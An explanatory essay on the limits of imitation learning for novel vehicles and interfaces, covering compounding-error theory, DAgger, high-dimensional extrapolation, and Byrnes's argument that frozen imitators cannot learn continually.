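# Whether AI trained by imitation can handle radically new vehicles and interfaces

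## How imitation training works, and what makes a technology new to it

Imitation learning methods train a machine to act by having it reproduce the recorded behaviour of someone who already knows what to do. Engineers use them for self-driving cars, robot arms and software that operates a computer screen, and the first stage of training a language model works the same way. All of these need recordings, which exist only for machines that somebody has already used. Suppose a company trains a driving controller on thousands of hours of logs from ordinary cars, then installs it in a heavy van that nobody has driven, with four wheels that each turn independently so that it can move sideways into a parking space. Can the controller still drive the van? If so, is that because the van is similar enough to the cars in the logs, or because the controller learns how the van behaves by driving it?

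The two explanations are easy to confuse from outside, since the van arrives either way, but they lead to different expectations about the next vehicle. If the controller relies on resemblance, it will fail once a vehicle is strange enough, and more old driving logs will help only where the old cars happen to behave like the new one. If it learns from the vehicle itself, it has no such obvious limit, but we still have to explain where it got that ability.

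### Copying recorded actions

A demonstration is a recording of what a competent operator observed and did. *Robot Learning* (2025), a tutorial built around Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, describes demonstrations stored as a table of joint positions and commands over time, video from each camera, and notes on the task, the kind of robot and the frame rate. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from these recordings, treats each recorded moment as a separate problem of predicting the operator's next action from the observation.

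Write o for the observation, a for the action, and π(a | o; θ) for the probability that a neural network with weights θ gives to that action. Training looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)

The sum runs over every moment t of every demonstration. If the driver in the log turned the wheel two degrees left and the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the moment contributes about −0.1; if the network gave it 0.01, the moment contributes −4.6. So training moves probability towards whatever the drivers did. (When the network outputs a single steering angle with a fixed Gaussian spread around it, maximising the sum comes to the same thing as minimising the squared gap between its angle and the driver's.)

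A language model in its first stage of training maximises the same sum, with the text so far as the observation and the next token (a fragment of a word) as the action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. This stage produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text and is therefore purely an imitator, like a driving network trained only on logs.

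Reinforcement learning (RL) instead has the system act, gives it a reward for how well things went, and shifts it towards the actions that earned more, without demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that an imitator never observes the reward. It has only the expert's behaviour, and its designers hope it will earn about as much reward as the expert. Engineers often prefer imitation because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is easier than writing down a score for grasping, and because it avoids a long period of blind exploration.

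Many systems are trained first by imitation and then by RL. If a controller that practised by RL on a thousand simulated vehicles copes with a new one, its success may well come from that practice rather than from imitation. A network that only copies an expert is still a pure imitator even if the expert learned by RL, as in Foster and colleagues' experiments.

The sum above has no term for what happened next. It contains pairs of observation and action, and a network can do well on it without any representation of why the driver braked, how far the car took to stop, or where the driver was going. (A network may pick some of that up anyway, if it helps to predict the driver. But the objective doesn't ask for it.)

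### Why small errors grow

A network that steers a car slightly wrong changes its own next input, whereas one that mislabels a photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. If the car drifts thirty centimetres towards the kerb, it is somewhere the drivers in the logs seldom went. The training distribution (the range of situations the data came from, and how often each occurs) therefore holds few examples of how to get back, and the network's next prediction is likely to be worse. That error moves the car further out, to places even rarer in the logs, until it is out-of-distribution, meaning in a situation that the training distribution almost never produces. Researchers call this process compounding error.

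*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's classic bound on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert it copies. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Then over T steps, the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². This is because each of the T steps carries a chance of about ε of the first mistake, and a mistake can spoil every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

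With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figure would be 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but real examples come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one from Kääriäinen in which a predictor reads its own previous output, and their formula for it gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate.

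Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets that policy act, and records the situations it gets into. The expert then marks the right action for each situation, and DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset and trains again on all the data. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. They tested DAgger on steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat the earlier methods in both games.

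DAgger guarantees an extra loss of order uTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the situations the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and u = 1 gives the 0.1 from before. If a single mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, which puts the bound back at 10. The improvement therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable as well as on the algorithm. It also depends on having an expert, and there is none for a van that nobody has driven.

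Foster and colleagues later showed that learning from recordings alone does not always make the extra cost grow with T². The extra cost grows only in proportion to T if training uses the log-probability objective above, the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the network can represent the expert's policy. If the total payoff also has a fixed ceiling regardless of the task's length, the extra cost need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert stayed flat or shrank slightly as the task got longer. Quadratic growth remains for policies that use separate parameters at every step, and for experts who act at random unless a condition much like recoverability holds. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* adds that ordinary next-token training can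 amplify errors again when the network cannot represent a policy that matches the expert's.

The reassuring results require an imitator that picks exactly the expert's action nearly all the time, which makes sense for words or chess moves. But a steering angle is a real number, so an imitator can stay very close to the driver's angle at every moment without ever matching it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. They constructed control problems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. For any imitator whose actions vary smoothly and deterministically with the situation, some problem in this family makes the error in operation over T steps at least 1.05ᵀ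 times the training error, up to a ceiling and a constant factor. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. For systems that are unstable without the expert's corrections, the factor is 2ᵀ, which passes a thousand after ten steps, and given enough dimensions it holds for every method of learning from recordings alone.

One of their illustrations has just a single number in it, the deviation x from the expert's path. In one version of the machine a deviation doubles at each step; in the other it doubles and changes sign. The controller can add a correction. Experts never leave the path, so their recordings fit both versions equally well. A correction of −2x cancels the deviation in the version that doubles, and in the version that flips it makes matters worse, giving −4x. In general a correction of kx multiplies the deviation by 2 + k in one machine and by −2 + k in the other, and for every k at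 least one of those has size 2 or more. (The doubling is for arithmetic's sake. Any growth factor above 1 does the same.)

The imitator fails here because it doesn't know the dynamics, meaning how the device's state changes in response to commands. Simchowitz and colleagues state that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable, though this might take a great deal of computation. This matters for the van because its makers have a specification and very likely a simulator, which contain information that no driving log does.

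They also tested this experimentally. On their hardest stable system, error on held-back recordings fell during training while performance in operation got worse, and a controller issuing random commands beat every trained policy they tried. Some techniques already common in robotics did better than plain behaviour cloning. One is action chunking, in which the policy selects several actions at a time and carries them out without checking the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking keeps the learned behaviour stable if the machine is stable when left alone. They also recommend adding noise during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show experts recovering from small errors they would not otherwise make. Looking ahead may not be essential to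 chunking's benefit, since *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy acting on a delayed view of the state gets the same reduction in compounding error.

Converting steering angles into discrete tokens, so that a driving model can work like a language model, does not avoid the problem either. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that the small rounding errors can accumulate without limit if the machine is not stable enough.

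All of these theorems assume that the imitator runs on the same device the demonstrators used. The number ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations those demonstrators met. No one demonstrated driving the van, so there is no ε to put into the formula, and a controller that copied car drivers flawlessly could still steer the van off the road at the first bend.

### Four things a new device can change

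A device can be new in its appearance, its dynamics, its action space (the set of commands a controller can issue), or the goals or rules of its use, and it helps to consider each separately. For example, a controller could handle a van with an unfamiliar paint job but be unable to park one that moves sideways. The examples below pair vehicles with mixed-reality headsets, which are goggles that draw computer graphics over the wearer's view of the room.

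| What changes | In a vehicle | In a headset |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The cameras sit at the roof line of a van instead of behind a car's windscreen | Menus float, half transparent, over the wearer's kitchen instead of filling a monitor |
| Dynamics | The same pressure on the brake pedal takes twice the distance to stop a loaded van | A window keeps gliding after the wearer lets go of it |
| Action space | Each of the four wheels takes its own steering angle | Eye gaze and a pinch of the fingers replace the mouse pointer and the click |
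| Goals or rules of use | A delivery vehicle may drive on the pavement but must give way to everyone there | No window may cover another person's face |

A change in appearance alters o, the input to the network. The change is visible before the controller acts, and a wide enough range of training images may cover it.

Changes in dynamics are harder to notice. The view through a van's windscreen can be the same whether the van is loaded or empty, and the difference shows only when the driver braces to a stop. Even a change in controller settings can matter. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) analysed the low-level loop that drives a robot's motors towards the positions a policy commands. Its two main settings are stiffness, or how hard the motor pulls towards its target, and damping, or how strongly it resists fast movement. In the standard one-joint model, action errors of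 the same size cause larger position errors as stiffness increases and smaller ones as damping increases, even if the cameras and command format stay the same. Seo also shows that ranking two such settings by their error on recorded data can put them in the wrong order, so old logs may be a poor basis for certifying a controller for a modified machine.

A new action space can stop an imitator before it starts. The dataset format that *Robot Learning* describes opens with a schema that fixes the shape of every feature, the actions included. A network that learned from car logs typically outputs a steering angle, a throttle and a brake. The van wants four angles. Someone has to write a translation layer, or add new outputs that have never had any training, and whoever writes the translation has supplied part of the driving skill by hand. (With headsets this can be less clear-cut. An agent that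 emits "click at this point" can keep doing so if a programmer maps clicks to pinches, but then the agent is not really operating the new interface.)

Unlike the rest, goals and rules may be impossible to learn by watching how the machine responds. The pavement looks the same and the brakes work as usual, but the right action has changed. The controller has to learn the right action from another source, such as a written instruction, a score, or a person's objections. An imitator without any such source will competently carry on the old drivers' habits.

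Real devices usually change several of these at once. A report that an imitation-trained system "worked on a new vehicle" is easier to interpret when we know which of the four had changed and by how much.

### Interpolation and adaptation

A controller can succeed on the new van by interpolation or by adaptation. Interpolation works when a new case lies among the trained cases in the features the model uses. For example, the van brakes somewhat like a small lorry and turns somewhat like a car, and the logs contained both, so the network's ordinary response is good enough. Adaptation means changing behaviour based on evidence from the new device itself. For example, the controller brakes, detects that the van stops late, and brakes earlier from then on.

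A controller adapts when it changes its rule for choosing commands, so that the same view at the same speed leads to a different command in the thirtieth minute than in the first. Ordinary feedback doesn't change the rule. A controller that detects it is too far left and steers right is applying a rule it had from the start.

The standard geometric distinction between interpolation and extrapolation may not show where a network will work. In geometry, a new point lies among old ones if it falls inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the old points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation happens inside the hull and extrapolation outside it, so one might expect a network to be safe inside and to need some further ability beyond.

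In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the old ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. It shows that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d old points. For d = 100, that is about 1.1 × 10¹³ points. A million hours of driving video at ten frames a second contains 3.6 × 10¹⁰ frames, about three hundred times too few, and a camera image has far more than 100 dimensions.

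The cited threshold is much too low. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) derives how the hull fills the ball as points are added. Applied to 100 dimensions, its limiting formula implies that a new point has an even chance of landing inside the hull only once there are roughly 10⁹³ points. So many are needed because high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every new point is close to the edge in some direction that the old points do not cover, even when it comes from the same source as they do.

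New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when they are compared by the more compact features a trained network computes, rather than by pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a network already trained on it. When they kept 10 of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Networks of this kind classify photographs well, so being outside the hull evidently does not stop them.

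How far an input lies from the training data still matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also finds that test images fall outside the training hull, describes the extrapolation as significant but limited. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain classes of functions of very many variables, accurate and stable learning can extend beyond the region the data came from. The function from what a driver sees to what the driver's hands do may not belong to such a class.

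The definition of interpolation therefore depends on its last words, "in the features the model uses". A lane-keeping network may rely mostly on a few quantities, such as the distance to the line, the curvature of the road and the speed. The van can fall well within the range of the cars on those quantities even though every frame of its video is, strictly speaking, an extrapolation. We don't get a list of the features a model uses, so its behaviour is a better guide. To test this, a controller could drive each of two vans for a while, identical in appearance but with different brakes. If it comes to brake earlier in the van with the weaker brakes, it has adapted. If it ends up treating the two vans alike, it was interpolating, however well it drove.

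A trained network can store what it learns about a device in its weights or in its working memory. In-context learning uses the working memory and leaves the weights fixed. The input includes the recent past, so a controller that commanded hard braking two seconds ago can detect that the van barely slowed and respond differently now. For the machine with the unknown sign, no fixed correction works for both versions, but a controller with a memory can do nothing for one step, observe whether the deviation comes back with its sign reversed, and then apply the correction that fits. Simchowitz and colleagues list memory among the things that overcome the difficulty in their one-dimensional example. However, their 2ᵀ result for unstable systems in many dimensions also covers controllers with a full history. Clearing the memory also erases what the controller has learned in context, so it has to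 learn the device again on the next trip.

A weight update is a lasting change to the model's parameters. An engineer might fine-tune the network on logs from the new van, which means continuing training from where it left off. If a person drove the van to produce the logs, this is imitation again with one more demonstrator, and the van is no longer a vehicle that nobody has driven. If the controller produced the logs through its own attempts, the engineer needs a way to identify the good ones, usually a score, which makes the training RL.

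In-context learning is therefore the more interesting possibility for a pure imitator, because it needs no new teacher and no score at the time of use. Whether imitation can produce it is disputed, because the drivers in the logs had mostly finished learning their cars before recording began, so the logs contain little of that learning to imitate.

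## The argument that a way of learning cannot be copied

A company could also record people during their first weeks in unfamiliar vehicles, including their clumsy attempts. A controller that imitated enough of those recordings might pick up how people get used to a vehicle, and then get used to the new van the same way. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues against this idea in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He thinks imitation can capture what a person can do at a given moment, but not the process by which that person learns to do more.

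Continual learning usually means that a system keeps improving for as long as it runs. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now largely treat it as a matter of managing the model's context, meaning the text or other input it is working from. Byrnes means something more demanding. His central examples are RL programs that start from random weights and become experts, and a fifteen-year-old who becomes a world authority by thirty-five. Such learners acquire new ways of thinking as well as new facts, build later learning on earlier learning, and can work out things nobody has shown them. He doesn't believe any system of notes could replace the fifteen-year-old's twenty years of learning.

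### Watching a network learn Breakout

Byrnes's main example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q-network, a type of RL system from 2013, can learn the game from scratch. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score to expect after taking action a in situation s. After a move that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring Q(s, a) closer to

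r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is taken over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count slightly less. This is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects an earlier estimate using a later, better-informed one. At first the estimates are noise and the paddle moves at random. After roughly a million updates, the network plays well.

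Suppose we then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each of the deep Q-network's moves over that whole history. We freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by repeatedly producing the most likely next move. The transformer may well copy how the deep Q-network played at some stage. But Byrnes denies that it would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played far better than anything in the recording.

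His reasoning starts from how the deep Q-network improves. A program repeatedly changes its weights, each time starting from the result of the previous change. The frozen transformer has no such program. (Companies release language models in the same condition. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers may use feedback to train the next version, but the version people are talking to doesn't learn from them.) Only the transformer's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, can differ from one move to the next. To keep improving as the deep Q-network would, the transformer has to reproduce a second neural network in those activations, along with the accumulated effect of millions of changes to that network's weights.

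Byrnes thinks no transformer will do this in practice. He holds that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, with code that changes weights. But anyone who does that is running the learning algorithm, so the result no longer comes from imitation.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose Joe spends a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he was before the month or after it, because plenty of people at both levels have written things down. He doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns during the month, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years on a field missing from the training data.

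Byrnes grants that, in principle, an ideal imitator would copy the deep Q-network's learning as well as its play. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme for prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). One of those programs is the deep Q-network together with its update rule. Compared with a predictor that had the right program from the start, the scheme loses at most ℓ bits of accuracy in total, however long the history. If the program takes up ten kilobytes (80,000 bits), the loss averages less than a tenth of a bit per move over a million moves. From then on, the predictions track the real learner, including its later improvement.

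No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer searches only among the functions a transformer can compute and selects the one that most closely matches the recordings. That function might play Breakout decently but have no capacity to improve. Engineers also can't easily search for the right learning algorithm directly, because each candidate requires a full training run. Byrnes estimates that even ambitious searches choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

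The argument therefore depends on a judgement about what is practical, which Byrnes does not prove. The figure of a million steps makes this judgement look more secure than it is. A deep Q-network needs so many updates partly because it starts from random weights, and an imitator doesn't have to repeat them if a faster method gives the same result. For example, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights a little at a time, can take thousands of steps to fit a straight line to data, while a formula gives the same line at once. Byrnes is betting that no such shortcut exists for large learning algorithms, or that training would not find one.

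### A model that has never met linear algebra

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which someone trains a new language model from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that builds on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and test whether it can answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the ideas further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it can't.

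He reasons that almost any sentence in such a textbook connects one unfamiliar concept to another. For instance, an eigenvector is a vector that a given matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what matrices do to vectors. A transformer processes text in a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at its own position in the text and at earlier ones. What the model works out at layer 7 about the 12th token can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. If it takes several layers to make sense of matrices, then eigenvectors have to wait for the layers above those, and eventually there are no layers left. More textbooks don't help, because they add text but no layers.

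Another commenter stated more formally that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D successive steps of gradient descent in one forward pass (one trip through the layers, which produces one token), however long its context. A hundred layers would therefore allow perhaps a hundred steps, compared with the million in the Breakout example.

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of real weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. He also allows that future language models might reproduce what a population of brilliant people could figure out in a minute, because people can't get far with new concepts in a minute either. But when a student spends weeks with a book, their brain changes, and a sentence that was gibberish in the first week is readable in the fourth. A model with frozen weights has to make sense of the book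 afresh with every token it produces.

Nobody has run this experiment. Language models trained only on text from before 1931 come closest, but mathematicians were writing about matrices long before then. Byrnes points to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data, and the trouble models have with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. Both observations fit his theory, but they fit equally well with a milder one, in which models do learn from context, but inefficiently and unreliably.

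The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes roughly that milder view. It says that large models can often learn a new task well in context, and that the main difficulty is carrying what they learned over to later tasks. It also says that a particular achievement may not require continual learning, since language models have recently appeared to reach new insights in areas where a mathematician would still learn more efficiently.

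### Ways around the depth limit

The most direct reply to the thought experiment is that a language model can write notes as it works through the textbook, so it doesn't have to understand it in one pass. Each token it generates becomes input to the next pass, so once a conclusion from the top layer is in words, the lowest layer can use it. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of notes, the longest possible chain of dependent computations grows from 100 layers to a million. A commenter named Alex argued that the model might write itself an explanation of what a matrix is, and later passes could start from that explanation.

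A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can pass on at most about 17 bits per token in its written reasoning, whereas its activations at each position consist of thousands of numbers. This limit hardly matters for long multiplication, because the intermediate results are digits and the weights already encode what digits mean. Byrnes replies that explanations of new concepts are different, because the model has to read its own notes as it would a textbook, with the same frozen weights and the same number of layers. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. His post applies the argument equally to 10,000 passes of written reasoning.

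Alex thought such a text might well exist for some future model. It could use analogies suited to that model, and the model could try many explanations and learn to notice when one had failed. Neither had an experiment to settle it. Byrnes grants that a language model could follow written rules mechanically, as a computer executes a program, without understanding the result, but he considers this irrelevant to invention. It is more relevant to driving a van, where a controller that looked up the written rule "brake twice as early in this vehicle" would stop in time without any deep understanding of brakes.

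Alex also questioned the contrast between weights and activations. As a transformer reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache and uses them to process later tokens. For predicting the next token, it makes little difference whether a useful number is stored in the weights or in the cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) gives this some practical support. Its method trains a small cache for a set of documents in advance and reuses it for different requests, with a 26-fold gain in throughput at the same quality.

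This is good evidence that a cache can hold the results of learning. But Eyuboglu and colleagues produce theirs with a separate training procedure, and it is not yet known whether a frozen imitator can build an equally good one just by reading. One obstacle, another commenter pointed out, is that cache entries at the lower layers contain only the results of shallow processing, and a new token can't use the richer entries at a higher layer until it has been processed up to that layer.

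Changing the architecture can remove that obstacle. A recurrent network carries a state forward from one step to the next, so it can in principle keep updating that state indefinitely. NVIDIA describes a family of methods called test-time training, in which small sets of "fast weights" within the network keep changing while the model is in use. Several commenters concluded that Byrnes's argument was really against the standard transformer, not imitation. He agreed that a recurrent network with a billion-number state could in principle mimic the billion weights of another learner, but he expected that training would never find such a solution and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learner.

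Other commenters suggested that RL could teach a model to keep learning. As practice tasks get longer, a model that learns partway through a task will score better, so RL should favour the internal machinery for doing so. Alex thought RL could build this machinery, though inefficiently, and wasn't sure that imitation alone would. Byrnes doesn't think any outer training process, including RL, can teach a frozen model to learn continually in his sense. If he is wrong about RL, that would not refute the thesis in his title, because the model would have gained the ability through trial and error, not copying.

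### Imitating a person who is still learning

Byrnes had debated the matter before under *Alignment Proposal*, a plan for "adversarially robust augmentation and distillation" that relies on imitations of people being relatively safe. Its author, whom Byrnes addresses as Cole, objected that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. Cole considered a system that doesn't learn a poor imitation, perhaps because its training data were too narrow.

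Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero also learns, so by the same reasoning a good enough imitation of it would learn too. To give the two of them a concrete claim to disagree about, he imagined training AlphaZero on chess until it reached an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster strength, and then stopping. A transformer would be given as much data as anyone wants on how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500. It would then be frozen and have to continue the improvement to 3500 by itself. (By the Elo formula, a 2500 player's expected score against a 3500 player is 1/(1 + 10^2.5), or about three points in a thousand games.) Byrnes is very confident that the transformer would fail.

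Cole agreed that present methods wouldn't manage it but thought future ones could, given a chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero needs. Gwern sketched how a language model might do something similar for Go. The model writes out a board position with an estimated value for each point, explores the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each, and uses the results to improve its estimates. The resulting 196 positions fit in a context window of 200,000 tokens, which holds about 200 such boards. The model then updates its weights towards the improved estimates and starts again. Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree, because Gwern's scheme changes the weights and so counts as a learning algorithm in his sense, though a different one from AlphaZero's.

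Byrnes and Cole eventually agreed on two points. If engineers could write down a family of continual learning algorithms with adjustable settings, and human learning belonged to that family, Byrnes agreed that imitation could in principle find the settings that match a particular person. Cole agreed that imitating a learner requires starting with a strong continual learning algorithm. They still disagreed, mostly about whether anyone could build such a family in practice and whether the result should count as imitation. For the company with the van, this means that recordings of novice drivers might help tune a controller that already has some way of learning, even if Byrnes is right that they can't give a standard transformer that ability.

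### Attempts to distil a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried something close to the Breakout example in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded the complete training histories of RL agents, from early failures to later successes, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history so far. The aim was for the transformer to continue this pattern of improvement on a new task, playing better from one attempt to the next with its weights fixed. They reported that it did, and presented this as a learning algorithm running in context.

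*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* suggests more ordinary explanations. The transformer may repeat its previous attempt whenever that went well. Or, since good play tends to be more predictable than bad play, a setting that favours the most probable actions could push the model towards success without any learning. Byrnes adds that the training and test tasks were very similar. He wants researchers to distinguish between learning things from a teacher and learning how to learn from a teacher. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a game boss's weak point can then beat the boss in five minutes, but they are no better at discovering weak points.

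He also described an experiment that would distinguish the two. Researchers would train the imitator on a record of the teacher's learning that stops well before the teacher reaches its best performance, then check whether the imitator keeps improving beyond that point. In the same discussion, a commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample because one of its graphs seemed to show a student overtaking its teacher. The commenter withdrew the point because the student had probably trained on later stages of the teacher's learning that the graph left out.

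Later work has extended the method but, as far as Byrnes can see, has not passed this test. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, describe Algorithm Distillation as needing a lot of carefully curated data and sometimes being unstable to train. They modify the transformer's attention to reduce both problems. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, say that attention's computational demands had limited earlier experiments to simple tasks with short time horizons. They replace the transformer with a state-space model, a recurrent design that handles long histories with less computation. Byrnes found no learning curve in this later work where the student did better than the teaching examples in its context.

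The clearest results against a sweeping version of his claim come from much smaller problems. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that a simplified transformer block can carry out two standard RL update rules in its activations. They then trained transformers to mimic a teacher that applies those rules, and proved that training converges quickly to the right solution if it starts close enough to that solution and the training problems are varied enough. The trained models performed well on new, randomly generated problems. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (October 2026) also uses a teacher-mimicking objective and extends this line of work to Q-learning, the family that includes the deep Q-network.

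So imitation can instil a learning rule. In Liang and Lai's experiments, though, the rule works on problems small enough for a table to list every situation and action, and the training objective targets the rule directly. In a commenter's home experiment, a recurrent network similarly learned to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. It was trained on runs of 50 pulls and continued to learn sensibly up to the hundredth. Such a strategy needs only a count of pulls and the average winnings for each machine. A deep Q-network stores what it learns in its weights, and nobody has shown a frozen imitator continuing that kind of learning.

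### Putting what was learned into the weights

If frozen weights are the problem, engineers can update them, and Doc-to-LoRA, released by Sakana AI in February 2026, does this quickly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a network's large weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Engineers normally find these numbers by fine-tuning. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the first, to generate them at once from a document. The commenter who brought it up described this as guessing where the first few thousand steps of gradient descent would lead.

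The model then no longer has to keep the document in its context, which makes it different from Byrnes's frozen imitator. Byrnes called the idea cool but didn't accept it as continual learning in his demanding sense. His argument about depth may apply to the hypernetwork too, because it has a fixed number of layers. If it can't understand eigenvectors in one pass, it is not obvious how it could write an understanding of them into another network's weights. Another commenter noted that the additions in current use are also small, which limits how much new knowledge they can hold.

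A slower route is to let a model learn something in context, have it write out what it learned, and then train it on that text so that it no longer needs the context. Cole now leans towards thinking that occasional retraining like this would be enough for continual learning. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume, while *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects notes and long contexts alone to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes accepts that a system that keeps retraining itself would meet his definition of a genuine continual learner. He doubts that language models in a closed loop could use such retraining to invent new concepts, but treats that as outside the scope of his post. He also leaves aside whether language models are intelligent or could one day reach superintelligence, and takes no position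 in the post on how much of a current commercial model's ability comes from imitation.

### A new car, a new headset and a new science

Byrnes's post is about games and fields of knowledge, not vehicles or headsets. But his argument offers a way to compare such devices, by how much new understanding has to build on other new understanding. He doesn't apply this measure to particular devices, so doing so is an inference from his argument.

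An entirely new science belongs at the far end, next to linear algebra. Its concepts build on one another through many levels, and people need years to master them. Byrnes predicts that a frozen imitator will fail however many textbooks it has.

Adapting to a new car requires little learning that builds on earlier learning. The controller has to find out how strongly the brakes respond, how sharply the car turns and how wide it is, but it can learn each of these without the others. Estimating the brakes from the last few seconds of driving is well within the handful of steps that Byrnes concedes. Training might encourage this even without recordings of novices. If the logs come from many different cars, each with a driver who is used to it, the same view requires different commands in different cars, so an imitator will predict the driver better if it works out from recent events which kind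 of car it is in. The van with four independent wheels is harder because the controller has to learn what the wheels do in combination, but the chain of new ideas is still short.

It is less clear how much new understanding a headset requires. A user has to learn which gestures do what, then what the menus do, then how each program uses them. But if the designers have mostly rearranged familiar ideas such as windows, buttons and dragging, there may be little new to understand. Byrnes makes a similar point about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do them without learning anything new. Learning to use a headset whose conventions had no precedent and depended on one another would be more like learning linear algebra.

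In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes observes that a person who wants to pilot a new kind of teleoperated robot can figure it out and improve rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. He expects some future kind of AI to do the same, but he doesn't expect it to be a language model. He thinks in-context learning can match human learning over seconds but not over weeks, and a few hours falls between the two. If piloting the robot mostly requires estimating delays and arm lengths, a frozen imitator might manage it about as well as it would a new car. If each hour's skill depends on what the pilot learned in the hour before, the imitator should improve for the first few minutes and then level off, while a human pilot keeps getting better.

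## Language models that have read nothing written after 1930

A programming language released last year is only partly new to today's language models, because they were trained on millions of programs in older languages that work in much the same way. If a model writes a correct program in the new language, its training data may also have included a solution to the same problem. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes models look better at handling new things than they are.

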